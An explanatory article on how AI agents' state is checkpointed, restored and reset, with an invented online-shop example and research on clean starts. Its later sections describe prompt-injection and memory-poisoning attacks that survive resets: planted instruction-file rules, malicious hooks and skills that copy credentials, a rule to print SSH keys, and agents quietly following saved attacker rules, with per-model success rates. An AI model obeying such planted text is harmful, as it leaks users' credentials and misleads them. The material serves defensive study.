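# Clean starts, teardown and checkpoints for AI agents that act on production systems

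## What state an agent builds up and how it is saved or discarded

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools and act on other systems. Companies now let agents work on production systems, which are live systems that users or a business depend on. An agent may fix a fault in a web service, change a database or pay an invoice. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Tata Steel's report of more than 300 specialized agents in use, and a 2026 survey of enterprises in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action and 42% reported losing revenue to agent failures.

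As it works, an agent builds up execution state, which is everything from a run that can affect what the agent does next. This includes the conversation, edited files, running programs, access tokens and permissions people have given it. The operator can discard this state by starting each run in a new environment built from a trusted image, with nothing inherited from earlier runs (a clean start), and ending the run so that no process, credential, data or pending action remains usable (a sanitized teardown). The operator can also save the state so that the agent can continue from an earlier point after a crash or mistake. Anyone who runs agents for hours at a time will probably want to do some of each, but the two aims conflict because a saved copy of the state also preserves whatever had already gone wrong in it.

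### A run from start to end

In an invented example, a maintenance agent for an online shop has to patch a bug one night in the order service, the program that records purchases. The patch needs a database migration, a script that changes the structure of the tables, and the agent holds a credential to the production database to run it. The bug also overcharged some customers, so the agent has to issue 40 refunds, and one manager approves all 40 at once.

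The harness is the code around the model. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses the word for everything that executes between one model call and the next, which is the code that assembles the prompt, runs the tool calls and stores the history. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, tool definitions, a description of what the agent may touch, the current working directory and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the request and the output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls before the final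 message ends the loop.

In the shop's case, the model first asks to read the order service's code. The harness runs that command in a sandbox, an isolated container or small virtual machine that limits what the command can reach, and appends the file to the prompt. Later calls edit the code, start a test copy of the service and run the tests. The agent deploys the patch and runs the migration against the production database. The harness then shows the manager the list of refunds, records the approval and makes 40 calls to the payment provider. Finally, the agent reports that the work is finished.

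The model's weights do not change while the agent runs, so everything that carries over from one step to the next is stored outside them, in eight places.

### Where the state lives

The prompt is the text the model reads on its next call. For the shop agent, it contains the task, the tool definitions, the code read so far and the latest test output. Every model can read only a limited amount of text, so when the prompt grows too long, the harness compacts it by replacing older turns with a summary, which loses some information. Shah and Kathrotia cite a set of tests called ConPACT, in which compaction methods kept on average only 17% of the constraints users had set. An instruction such as "check the order number before each refund" could drop out of the prompt halfway through the 40 refunds.

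It would still be in the session history, the full transcript that the harness keeps outside the prompt. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that stores each session apart from the harness, as a log that only grows. When a harness crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event. The shop agent's history includes all 40 refund calls and the payment provider's answers.

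Persistent memory remains after a run ends. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, begins each session with a fresh prompt and none of the earlier conversation, but according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, it can carry over its own notes from past sessions and a file of the user's standing instructions. LangGraph, LangChain's agent framework, similarly separates conversation state from longer-term memory. A checkpointer saves the state of one conversation thread, while a "store" holds facts and preferences that many threads share. The shop's harness has a small memory database containing a note, written during an earlier run, about how the shop deploys its services.

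An agent also builds up workspace files (the patched code, the migration script, a spreadsheet of the 40 orders) and running processes (the shell, the test copy of the order service, anything the agent started in the background). *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) argues that these should be handled together, because a process keeps files open and holds their contents in memory. If someone restores the old files but leaves the process running, it keeps working from contents that are no longer on the disk. The paper also explains why agents made this problem harder. An early agent that only handled text could undo a step by cutting the end off its prompt, but doing that does not restore a deleted file or remove an installed package.

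Credentials and approvals determine what the agent is able and allowed to do. In the shop, the database credential is an environment variable in the sandbox, where the migration script and any other program the agent starts can read it. Anthropic's hosted agents similarly began by running model-written code in the same container as the credentials. Anthropic then moved access tokens out of the sandbox's reach. For many tools, a proxy now fetches the token from a vault and makes the outside call on the agent's behalf. The manager's approval is a record that the shop's harness keeps next to the conversation. Shah and Kathrotia would instead keep it in a store that the agent cannot modify, because the agent can change its environment and memory, and a rollback cuts the session history short.

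The model server has its own cache, the key/value (KV) cache, which stores intermediate results from reading the prompt so that the next call doesn't have to recompute them. Zhang and Yang (2026) point out in *Aborted but Not Forgotten* that a serving session may keep these results after the application has deleted the text they came from, whereas a cache that matches entries by the exact content of a request reuses results only for text the request still contains.

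The last kind of state is in the outside world, and includes the production database with its new table structure, the deployed patch, and the refunds on the payment provider's books. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws its main distinction between local state (the files and processes in the agent's sandbox) and remote state. A service provider owns the remote state, and the agent can see or change it only through the service's interface.

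### Saving, returning and discarding

A checkpoint is a saved copy of part of an agent's state, from which the agent can continue. A snapshot is a copy of a whole machine. Vendors use both words loosely. LangGraph, for instance, uses the name StateSnapshot for something much smaller than a machine. Restoring a checkpoint means loading the saved copy back into place. Resuming and rolling back both involve a restore, but they differ in where the agent continues from and what it loses.

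Resuming continues an interrupted run from its latest saved state and aims to lose nothing. A rollback deliberately returns the agent to an earlier checkpoint and continues from there, dropping later work. Claude Code has a command for each. According to Anthropic, resuming a session restores the messages, tool calls and results, among other things. It usually also restores the model the session was using and, depending on how the user resumes, the permission mode. A tool that was still running when the old process died does not run again, and background shell commands do not restart. The rewind command works inside a session. Claude Code makes a checkpoint before each user prompt, and the user can return the code, the conversation or both to that point.

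After a crash, resuming an agent can amount to an unintended rollback. If the last save is older than the last action, resuming loses the record of that action.

A fork starts a second run from a checkpoint and leaves the existing run unchanged. Guo and colleagues use forks to let an agent try alternatives in parallel. Teardown ends a run and discards its environment. E2B, which rents out cloud sandboxes for agents, distinguishes teardown from a pause. Its *Sandbox persistence* describes a "paused" state, from which a sandbox can resume with its processes and variables intact, and a "killed" state, from which it cannot. Killing the shop agent's sandbox would not be a sanitized teardown, though, because the database credential would still work for anyone who had a copy.

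### Three recovery boundaries

No common checkpoint covers all eight places. Wu and colleagues examined 12 systems that can save and restore agents, and sorted them by what they call the recovery boundary, the line between the state that a rollback restores and the state that it leaves as it is. Their model treats an agent as a set of components that change independently, such as the conversation, a sub-agent or the file system. A checkpoint saves the states of some subset of these, K. After a rollback at time *t*, the agent continues from

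(saved states of the components in K, whatever states the other components now have, the outside world as it stands at time *t*).

A component outside K may have changed since the checkpoint or restarted from scratch. The combined state after a restore may therefore not match any earlier moment, which can cause trouble even when the restore is exact. Any change the agent has made outside the boundary is an external effect, as the 40 refunds are in every system described here.

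The narrowest boundary covers only framework state, and LangGraph is the usual example. In LangGraph, a developer describes the agent's work as a graph whose nodes call the model or a tool. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, LangGraph saves a checkpoint at every "super-step", one tick of the graph in which all the nodes scheduled for that tick run. The checkpoint records the graph's values (typically messages and intermediate results), which nodes come next, the pending tasks and a pointer to the previous checkpoint. A graph with two nodes in sequence leaves four checkpoints: an empty one, one with the user's input, and one after each node. If the shop agent had one node each for the patch, the migration, the approval and the refunds, it would leave six. None would fall between the first refund and the fortieth, because LangGraph saves a node's output only when the node finishes.

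The developer also chooses when LangGraph writes checkpoints. In "sync" mode it writes each one before the next step begins. In "async" mode it writes while the next step is running, with a small risk that a crash loses the checkpoint, and in "exit" mode it writes only when the whole graph stops. In every mode, checkpoints exclude files, processes and outside services. When someone returns to an earlier checkpoint, the nodes before it do not run again, but LangChain's *Use time-travel* warns that the nodes after it do, including their model calls and requests to outside services.

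Cline, a coding agent that works inside a code editor, saves the workspace files in a "shadow" Git repository, a version history separate from the project's own. It commits their current state after each tool use, whether a file edit or a shell command, and includes files that the project's own Git does not track. According to Cline's *Checkpoints*, a user can restore only the files, cut back only the conversation, or do both. Wu and colleagues note that workspace checkpoints generally leave out process memory, installed system software, active services and any file outside the chosen workspace.

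Coding agents differ in which file changes they can undo. Claude Code tracks only the edits the agent makes with its file-editing tools, so a rewind does not undo changes made by shell commands. If the shop agent had patched the order service with a shell command, Cline could restore the old code, but Claude Code's rewind could not.

E2B has the widest boundary of the three, a whole virtual machine with its memory. E2B's *Sandbox snapshots* describes a copy of the sandbox's file system and memory, including running processes, which is made only when the developer's code requests it. The sandbox pauses briefly, drops its network connections and then keeps running. One snapshot can start any number of new sandboxes. E2B also offers a lighter version that saves only the disk. *Filesystem-only snapshots* demonstrates it with a small script that writes a file, starts a background process, pauses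 without saving memory and resumes. The file is still there, but the process is gone because the sandbox has rebooted. E2B's templates build a sandbox from a written definition and produce the same one every time. A clean start uses something like a template, since a snapshot captures whatever happened to be in the machine at that moment.

Copying a machine takes longer than saving a list of messages, which affects how often people do it. E2B says pausing a machine takes about 4 seconds per GiB of memory. Dong and colleagues ran E2B on their own hardware with coding tasks and measured about 1.07 seconds per checkpoint. Their own system, DeltaBox, took 10.83 milliseconds because it copies only what has changed. In their tests, a typical step changed 12.2% of process memory and around 0.005% of the file system. If similar results hold outside the laboratory, saving a full machine after nearly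 every action becomes practical, and operators will have many more copies to manage. By default, LangGraph, Cline and E2B keep checkpoints without a time limit.

The table lists what a checkpoint would contain if the shop had built its agent on each of these three systems and, with E2B, had run the harness outside the sandbox.

| State in the shop agent's run | LangGraph | Cline | E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
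| Conversation with the model | Yes | Yes, restorable apart from the files | No |
| Manager's approval, recorded by the harness | Yes | Yes, if it is in the conversation | No |
| Deployment note in the memory database | No | No | No |
| Patched code, migration script, list of orders | No | Yes | Yes |
| Running test copy of the order service | No | No | Yes |
| Database credential in an environment variable | Only if a command printed it into the conversation | Only if a project file or the conversation contains it | Yes |
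| Model server's cache | No | No | No |
| Migrated production tables, deployed patch, 40 refunds | No | No | No |

The E2B column depends heavily on where the harness runs. Anthropic's first design for its hosted agents put the session, the harness and the sandbox in a single container. A snapshot of a machine set up this way would contain the conversation and the approval as well as the credential. It would allow a more complete recovery, but it would also be far more valuable to a thief.

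The bottom row is "No" wherever the harness runs. Guo and colleagues built Planarian to change that. For each supported call to an outside service, it records a compensating action, a further call that reverses the first, and a rollback runs those actions. For a database, it saves the original rows in the same transaction that changes them. Compensating actions depend on the service having an operation that undoes the change, and there may be none for a refund that has already reached a customer's bank account.

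## Why clean starts limit damage

A clean start has a more modest goal than Planarian's compensating actions. It is meant to keep problems in one run from affecting the next, and it doesn't repair harm already done.

### What counts as a clean start

A clean start requires both a trusted image and a new environment that inherits nothing. An image is a fixed copy of an operating system with its tools and settings. An operator can reasonably trust an image if they know what went into it and no agent can change it. Most quicker ways to get an agent that looks fresh leave something behind from the old environment.

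Clearing the conversation empties the prompt but does not remove files, running programs or credentials. Suppose the shop's agent installed a testing package that contained malicious code while patching the order service, and the package added a line to the shell's startup file. The next night, someone clears the conversation and asks the agent to update product descriptions. The line runs as soon as the agent opens a shell, and it can read the database credential.

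Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, measured a milder version of this with 16 models, each running in two agent frameworks. In every task, a user put a claim to the agent over five turns, for example that people should never throw away their belongings. The researchers then deleted the conversation, the temporary tool outputs and the runtime cache, and asked three neutral questions in a new chat in the same workspace. The new answers still relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it in its notes, and in 35.6% of runs where it had not. The agents chose what to save, so the two groups of runs may also differ in other ways. But when the researchers strongly instructed one model not to save such claims, its failure rate fell back to that of runs that had saved nothing, which suggests that the claims persisted mainly through the notes.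 Between tasks, the researchers used something much closer to a clean start, beginning each run in a sandbox restored from a frozen baseline and discarding it afterwards.

Restarting the agent's process gives it fresh memory, which clears a memory leak or a hung connection. A restart leaves the disk unchanged, so the new shell reads the same startup file. Background programs from the old run may also keep running.

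A "warm" snapshot is a copy of a machine that has already booted and loaded its software, so new sandboxes restored from it can skip that work. Whether a restored sandbox is clean depends on what happened on the original machine before the operator took the snapshot. If the operator built that machine from a trusted image and no agent had worked on it yet, restoring the snapshot is about as good as building from the image again. If an agent had already run a task there, every sandbox started from the snapshot inherits whatever that task changed.

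A platform might keep 20 containers running so that tasks don't have to wait, and empty a container's working folder after each task. The next task in that container doesn't get a clean start, because the previous task's installed packages, shell startup file and background programs are still there. Adding more cleaning steps helps with accidents, but to be sure of removing an attacker's changes, the operator would have to list every place a task could have written to.

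Keeping machines ready in advance is fine as long as nobody reuses them. RunsOn, whose software runs build machines in a customer's own cloud account, offers a warm pool. According to RunsOn's *Security*, it starts these machines ahead of time, and each one runs a single job and then terminates.

### The argument and its exceptions

The argument for clean starts has three steps:

1. Some tasks corrupt the state they run in.
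2. Corruption harms later tasks only if they inherit it.
3. Replacing the environment from a trusted image stops the inheritance.

If all three always held, giving every task a clean start would confine each corruption to the task that caused it.

Some tasks clearly corrupt state, meaning that they change it in a way that makes a later task go wrong. They might leave behind malicious code, a false note or a slow memory leak, or delete a configuration file. Agents also change their environments a great deal. *Readie* (2026), which presents a system for starting sandboxes quickly, reports that agents imported new software packages after their first turn in 30.8% of 6,833 recorded sessions. Most such changes are presumably harmless and many are useful, but a clean start discards them all. The case for clean starts therefore depends mainly on how often a change does harm, which probably varies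 a lot with what the agent reads and installs.

The claim that corruption harms later tasks only through inheritance has more exceptions. If the malicious package sends the database credential to an attacker, the attacker can use it from another machine long after the sandbox is gone. If the agent runs a faulty migration, the damage stays in the production tables, where every later task will encounter it. The corruption may also affect a task running at the same time on the same host. The corrupted task can keep doing harm until its own run ends, so an operator who puts a week of work into one run gets only one clean start a week.

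Whether replacing an environment stops the new one from inheriting problems depends first on the image it starts from. If malicious code gets into the image, each clean start installs it again. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for protecting software from tampering while companies build and distribute it. Its draft rules for build environments assume full trust in the software that comes with the image. An outdated image can also keep a security hole that others have patched. GitHub, which rents out machines for building and testing code, updates the tools in its images every week.

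Replacing the environment also does not clear state that the operator keeps outside it, such as the shop's memory database. Researchers have built attacks that use such state to return after a reset.

### How much resets help

A simple model shows why the interval between resets matters so much. Suppose an agent handles *n* tasks one after another in the same environment, and each task corrupts the state with probability *p*. The corruption then stays until a reset. Task *k* starts on clean state only if all *k* − 1 tasks before it left the state clean, so the probability that it starts on corrupted state is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1). Adding this up over all the tasks gives the expected number that start on corrupted state:

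*n* − (1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*) / *p*

Suppose each task has a probability *p* = 0.002 of corrupting the state, and *n* = 500 tasks run in sequence without a clean start. These values are assumed. On average, only one task corrupts anything, but about 184 tasks start on corrupted state. There is a 37% chance that no task corrupts the state, but once one does, every later task starts on corrupted state.

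With a reset every 10 tasks, the formula applies to each group separately, and the total falls to about 4.5. For short intervals of *m* tasks, the total is roughly *n* × *p* × (*m* − 1) / 2, so halving the interval slightly more than halves the total. Resetting before every task brings it to zero, though the task that causes the corruption still occurs at any interval.

Now suppose that a share *s* = 0.2 of corruptions lands in surviving state, which outlives a clean start because the operator keeps it outside the environment. Resets never clear these corruptions, so they build up over all 500 tasks at 0.2 × 0.002 = 0.0004 per task.

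| Resets | Tasks starting on corrupted state, if resets clear everything | The same, if a fifth of corruptions survive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 184 | 184 |
| Every 10 tasks | 4.5 | 50 |
| Every task | 0 | 47 |

Resetting every task instead of every 10 tasks barely changes the right-hand column. An operator in that position would gain far more from cleaning up the memory database than from resetting more often.

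The model inflates the figure of 184 by assuming that corruption harms every later task and that nobody notices it. Someone would probably notice a broken tool within a few tasks, but hidden malicious code could go unnoticed for much longer. The model also assumes that the image is clean, which overstates the benefit of resets.

The assumption most likely to mislead is that the tasks are independent, because a malicious input will corrupt the state each time the agent reads it. Suppose a support ticket contains hidden instructions, and the agent reads and obeys it in every tenth task. Without resets, 490 of the 500 tasks start on corrupted state. With a reset before every task, none do, but the 50 tasks that read the ticket still go wrong. The resets prevent most of the harm, but tasks that read the ticket will keep failing until somebody deletes it or the agent stops obeying it.

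### Where the idea comes from

Engineers were restarting programs on purpose long before AI agents existed. In *Software rejuvenation* (1995), Huang, Kintala and colleagues at AT&T Bell Labs proposed gracefully stopping programs that have to run continuously and restarting them at once from a clean internal state, ideally when they had little to do. They built a reusable module for this that took little work to add to an existing Unix program, and described using it in a system that collected telephone billing data.

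They also worked out when a restart is worth its cost. In 2000, Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi, in *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*, put this in a more general form. In their model, a program runs well for an average time μ₀ and then degrades, which does not stop it but means that it may now fail. A failure takes an average time μₐ to repair, at a cost of cₛ per unit of time. The operator can instead restart the program at a time *t* after it degrades, which takes a shorter average time μ_c at a lower cost c_p. If *F*(*t*) is the probability that the degraded program has failed by time *t*, the long-run cost per unit of time is

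[cₛ μₐ *F*(*t*) + c_p μ_c (1 − *F*(*t*))] / [μ₀ + μₐ *F*(*t*) + μ_c (1 − *F*(*t*)) + *A*(*t*)]

where *A*(*t*) is the average time the program spends degraded before it fails or the operator restarts it. The numerator is the expected cost of one cycle, and the denominator is the cycle's expected length.

The best choice of *t* depends on how the risk of failure changes while the program is degraded. If the risk rises over time, there can be an optimal wait before restarting. If it stays constant, the operator learns nothing by waiting, and the best policy is to restart either as soon as the program degrades or not at all. Dohi and colleagues assume that the operator can see when degradation begins. Someone running an agent usually can't see when its state becomes corrupted, so the nearest practical equivalent to restarting at once is to restart after every task.

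This work supports restarting software that wears out by accident, but it is less relevant to attacks. A restart clears the program's memory but may leave its files unchanged. Huang and colleagues also suggest restarting long computations from an earlier checkpoint, and Garg, Huang and colleagues study the two techniques together in *Minimizing Completion Time of a Program by Checkpointing and Rejuvenation*. Restarting from a checkpoint makes sense for a memory leak, but if an attacker changed something before the checkpoint, the restart brings the change back. Dohi and colleagues note that restarting doesn't fix the underlying fault either, so the program begins to wear out again. Similarly, a restarted agent can be fooled again by the same support ticket.

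The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applies a similar idea to deliberate attacks. One measure in its catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, SI-14 "Non-persistence", is to start chosen components in a known state and terminate them at the end of each session or at regular intervals. NIST reasons that skilled attackers will sometimes succeed, so an organization should give them less time to use what they have gained. Regular replacement also means the organization does not first have to find out whether an attacker got in, which is often difficult.

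Optional additions to SI-14 address three weak points of a plain restart by having the organization take replacement software from trusted sources (such as read-only media or secure offline storage), delete information it no longer needs, and close connections after use. NIST also warns against replacing components so often that the system becomes unstable.

SI-14 is a recommendation from experts with reasons attached, and it comes without measurements of how many attacks non-persistence prevents. Nor does it mention agents. NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI, but NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a project page updated in October 2026, still lists the guidance for single agents and for groups of agents as proposed. (The page refers to "super intelligence" because a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to use that term in place of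 "artificial intelligence".)

The closest precedent is in software delivery. When a programmer changes code, a machine called a runner typically builds and tests the program. A runner's position is much like an agent's because it executes code that many people have written, often with credentials for publishing the result. In the SolarWinds attack, which SLSA gives as an example, the attacker compromised the build platform and installed an implant that added malicious behavior during every later build.

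SLSA's *Producing artifacts* now requires platforms at Level 3, its highest build level, to provide a new environment for each build and prevent any build from influencing a later one. Builds that overlap in time must not affect each other either, which resets alone do not prevent. SLSA does not cover compromise of the platform itself, for example by a malicious insider.

GitHub (2021) added single-use runners for customers who run builds on their own machines. GitHub removes each of these runners from the service after one job. It says this design limits the exposure of sensitive material from earlier jobs and reduces the risk that a compromised runner receives new jobs. The customer still has to wipe the machine, according to GitHub's *Self-hosted runners reference*, so registering a runner as single-use does not by itself give the next job a clean start. On GitHub's hosted service, each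 runner is a new virtual machine, except for the smallest type, which runs in a container on a shared machine.

GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment* describes a coding agent that gets its own temporary environment on the same infrastructure. Single-use runners show that companies can replace environments routinely and at a large scale, but not how much harm this prevents, since neither GitHub nor SLSA compares them with reused machines.

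### What clean starts cost

The most visible drawback of clean starts is the wait. In a test for *Readie*, a sandbox with three additional packages took 17.4 seconds to become ready, 15.0 of which were spent downloading and unpacking the part of the image that held the packages. Start-up time also depends on the type of machine. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the environments in which developers train coding agents, using 100 trials for each configuration. Median start-up times differed by more than a factor of 100, with commercial hosted sandboxes the fastest and virtual machines rented from a cloud provider the slowest. On the heaviest of the three workloads, however, the rented machine took only about 1.9 times as long as the hosted sandbox, because the work itself took up most of the time. Frequent resets therefore mainly slow down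 agents that do many small tasks.

The inheritance model gives a rough idea of when a reset is worth the wait. Resetting before every task instead of every second task adds one start-up, *c*, for every two tasks. It also removes a probability *p* that the second task starts on corrupted state and causes harm *h*, measured in the agent's time. The extra reset is worthwhile when *c* is less than *p* × *h*. With a start-up of 17.4 seconds and *p* = 0.002, *h* must exceed 8,700 seconds, or about 2 hours and 25 minutes. The harm could easily be greater than that if the task holds a production database credential. It might not be for an agent that drafts text and has no credentials, so resetting that agent every few tasks may be enough.

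Operators can shorten start-up time by putting more software into the image beforehand. GitHub did this for its coding agent and cut start-up time by more than 20%, on top of a 50% improvement a month earlier, according to its *Copilot cloud agent starts 20% faster with Actions custom images* (2026). But a larger image contains more software that the operator has to trust and keep up to date.

No image will contain every package an agent needs, because the agent decides what it needs as it works. In the sessions analyzed for *Readie*, agents kept requesting new packages until turn 3.7 on average, and snapshots from earlier runs were often useless to later ones. The agent has to fetch the missing packages again after each clean start. If it downloads them from a public source, every download is another chance to pick up a malicious version. A shared package cache is faster, but it sits outside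 the environment, so one task could plant a false entry that the next task installs. SLSA addresses this by requiring that a build produce identical output with or without the cache.

A clean start can also destroy the evidence of what the agent did if the logs are on the machine that the operator deletes. GitHub recommends sending runner logs to outside storage before using single-use runners in production.

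The last drawback of clean starts is lost context, and avoiding that loss is one of the main reasons to keep an environment running for a long time. After a clean start, the shop's agent doesn't know which approaches it tried the night before or why it rejected them, and it has to reread the order service's code. The shop could let the agent write a handover note at the end of each run, like the deployment note already in its memory database. The note would save a lot of rereading, but any mistake or planted instruction in it would also reach the next run.

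## What survives a clean start

Operators keep some state on purpose, such as a handover note and the rest of the shop agent's memory database. Other state, such as a code editor's settings, survives because nobody thought of it as part of the agent's state. As in the inheritance model, more frequent resets clear neither kind. In 2026, several research groups measured how harmful text gets into surviving state and how often agents then act on it.

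### Five routes around a reset

| State | Who can write to it | When it takes effect | Why a new sandbox doesn't clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory notes and instruction files | The user, the agent, any program with access to the files | At the start of a session, or when the agent opens them | The operator copies or mounts them into each new sandbox |
| Start-up hooks and editor settings | The user, the agent, any package that runs an install script | When the harness or editor starts, often before the model reads anything | They sit in a home folder or project that the operator reuses |
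| Installed skills | The skill's publisher | When a task calls for the skill, or at start-up if it includes a plugin | The operator reinstalls the same skills each time |
| Shared package caches and code repositories | Every person and agent with write access | When the agent installs a package or reads the code | They live on another machine, and each sandbox fetches from them |
| Base image | Whoever builds it, and the suppliers of its software | At every start | The new sandbox is a copy of it |

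Claude Code loads standing instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of each session, and Codex does the same with AGENTS.md. People often copy these files from public repositories, and so adopt every instruction in them (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026, *Bad Memory*). OpenClaw, an always-on agent that runs on a user's own computer, keeps its memory in plain text files. According to *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), OpenClaw does not check who changed those files, so it treats an attacker's note exactly like one of its own.

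Memory can also preserve harmful information without any attacker. In one set of tasks by Niu and colleagues, a user asks the agent to debug a connection problem and save the key findings. The agent reads the configuration file and may copy the password into its notes. If the shop's agent did this, the database credential would still be in its notes after the sandbox meant to contain it was gone.

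A hook is a command that the harness runs at a set moment, such as the start of a session. Some editors can also run a command when someone opens a project. Hooks run without the model reading or approving them, so even a very cautious model offers no protection. Gadgil and colleagues describe a demonstration by Cisco researchers in which a malicious package changed Claude Code's global memory files and a hook that runs whenever the user submits a prompt. The change persisted across all projects, sessions and reboots. Anthropic has since closed that particular path.

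Something similar happened outside the laboratory in May 2026, when a package compromise known as Mini Shai-Hulud wrote start-up hooks into agent settings. Uninstalling a package normally removes only its own files, so a hook it wrote elsewhere would probably remain. An operator cleaning up afterwards has to check the settings, including any copies in repositories and home folders, before starting new sandboxes from them.

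A skill is a set of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with code, that a user or agent can install from a marketplace. Niu and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's official marketplace. Some skills include a plugin, which OpenClaw loads into its own process at start-up. In 20 tasks with malicious plugins, the attack succeeded every time on OpenClaw and on NemoClaw, NVIDIA's version of it, with all five models tested. The plugin copied the credentials before the model received any text. The attack failed every time on SeClaw, a security-focused variant, because SeClaw doesn't load plugins from skills.

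A problem can remain in a code repository after someone removes its source. Gadgil and colleagues planted a rule in an instruction file requiring every new Python file to include code that prints the user's private SSH key (a login credential). Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the rule in 6 of 10 trials. When asked for another file in the same project in a later session, it did so in 10 of 10. The researchers think the model became less suspicious because its earlier file already contained the same code. Deleting the rule would have left that file in the repository, where the agent would find it again after a clean start.

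If an operator adds the packages that agents tend to install to the base image, the agents are influencing that image, so the operator should check each package first. An operator that runs its own copy of a model should take the same care with the model's weights. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) notes that anyone who modifies a model before it reaches the operator could add hidden behavior that appears only under certain conditions. Every new sandbox would then load the altered weights.

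Matsuoka mainly warns operators that cleaning up one of these places does not clean up the others. Deleting a malicious email does not remove a memory entry it has already caused, and replacing the model does not remove a malicious skill. Even an agent that can do no damage itself may pass the problem to one that can. In the shop, an agent that only writes product descriptions might save a bad note to the memory database, and the maintenance agent, which has the production credential, might read it that night.

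Up to early August 2026, Matsuoka found no public report of an attack that combined all of these steps into coordinated destruction across many agents, but researchers have tested most of the individual steps.

### How harmful text gets in and stays

Surviving state can do harm only after something writes harmful text into it. Gadgil and colleagues first tried to get Claude Code and Codex to change their own instruction files by showing them untrusted content. Simple attempts didn't work, so the researchers planted the text by hand and studied what happened afterwards.

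*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had far more success getting agents to save planted text. It ran 288 cases three times each on OpenClaw and Claude Code, pairing each system with GPT-5 and with Gemini-2.5-Flash. In one case, an expense record names Northstar Travel as the company to reimburse, but an imported note contains a rule that future summaries should name Harbor Clearing instead. When such rules came from outside content like this note, the agents saved them in 75% to 92% of runs, depending on the system and model.

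The two results are less contradictory than they look. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the user's task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, and the agent got a second chance if it didn't save the rule the first time. The 75% to 92% rate therefore applies to cases where a user unwittingly approves a bad rule, and would probably be much lower if the agent merely came across the rule while doing something else. It may also be easier to get an agent to save a note to memory than to change an instruction file, which the agent appears to treat as more authoritative.

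Some systems save text without the agent deciding to. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested web agents whose memory updates automatically after each session, using Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. The agents were given tasks that led to a web page with hidden instructions, followed by 20 unrelated tasks. One type of memory kept only the most recent text. Ordinary hidden instructions disappeared once this memory filled up, but the researchers' own instructions remained after every step, because the agent kept returning to the page and saving a fresh copy. A size limit on memory is therefore a poor substitute for cleaning it. Blocking the page's address would presumably have worked better, since the copies came from there.

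The other type of memory stored entries in a database and retrieved those most similar to the current task. The attack left about 240 copies there, and about 23 of the 50 entries retrieved for an unrelated task were malicious. With a database of 3,000 entries, this took 300 rounds of exposure, which is far more contact with one attacker than most agents are likely to have.

The attack's success rate depended heavily on how the harness saved the session. It was about 77% when the harness stored the raw history, about 12% when the model wrote a short reflection instead, and between 3% and 15% when the model extracted lessons for later use. Yang and colleagues warn against relying on condensed sessions for protection, since a malicious instruction that does get through becomes one of the agent's own rules. The reduction is still large, and many harnesses already condense sessions to save space.

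The effect of saved rules also fades slowly. Wang and colleagues ran a separate experiment on Claude Code with zero, two or four unrelated sessions between the exposure and the test. When the agent had saved the rule at the start, with GPT-5 it followed the rule 70% of the time with no sessions in between and 60% after four. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, the rate fell from 62.5% to 50%.

### What agents do with what they find

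After the exposure, Wang and colleagues removed the malicious content and started a new session with an ordinary task. For OpenClaw, they restored selected memory files into a fresh workspace, which is close to a clean start with surviving memory. Agents that had saved a rule from outside content followed it 59% to 76% of the time. Multiplying these rates by the share of rules saved gives the rate at which agents followed the attacker's rule in a later session across all exposures, which was 49% to 62.5%.

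These failures would be hard to spot. On average, in 56% of the cases where the agent had saved the rule, it made the attacker's choice while completing the task and otherwise behaving normally. In the expense example, the user gets a tidy summary that names the wrong company. GPT-5 judged the outcomes, which adds some uncertainty, but most are simple to check, such as whether the summary names Harbor Clearing.

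GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash date from 2025, and newer models might do better. Wang and colleagues ran one smaller test on the newer Claude Haiku 5.5, using web pages where a seller's image contained the malicious request. Only the agent's own memory carried over to the next session. The agent made the attacker's choice in 40% of cases, compared with 2.5% when the image was harmless.

Niu and colleagues tested a wider range of persistent state, with 60 tasks in which something tampers with the agent's memory or configuration. In 20 of them, the researchers planted a note in one conversation, restarted OpenClaw's main process and checked its effect in a second conversation. The other 40 have no such restart, so the overall results are only partly about survival. They cover five models on three platforms:

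| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 78% | 80% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 72% | 30% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 53% | 40% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10% | 18% | 32% |

The figures are the share of the 60 attacks that succeeded. The model mattered more than the platform, and extra security features did not help every model. More attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 on SeClaw than on the unprotected OpenClaw.

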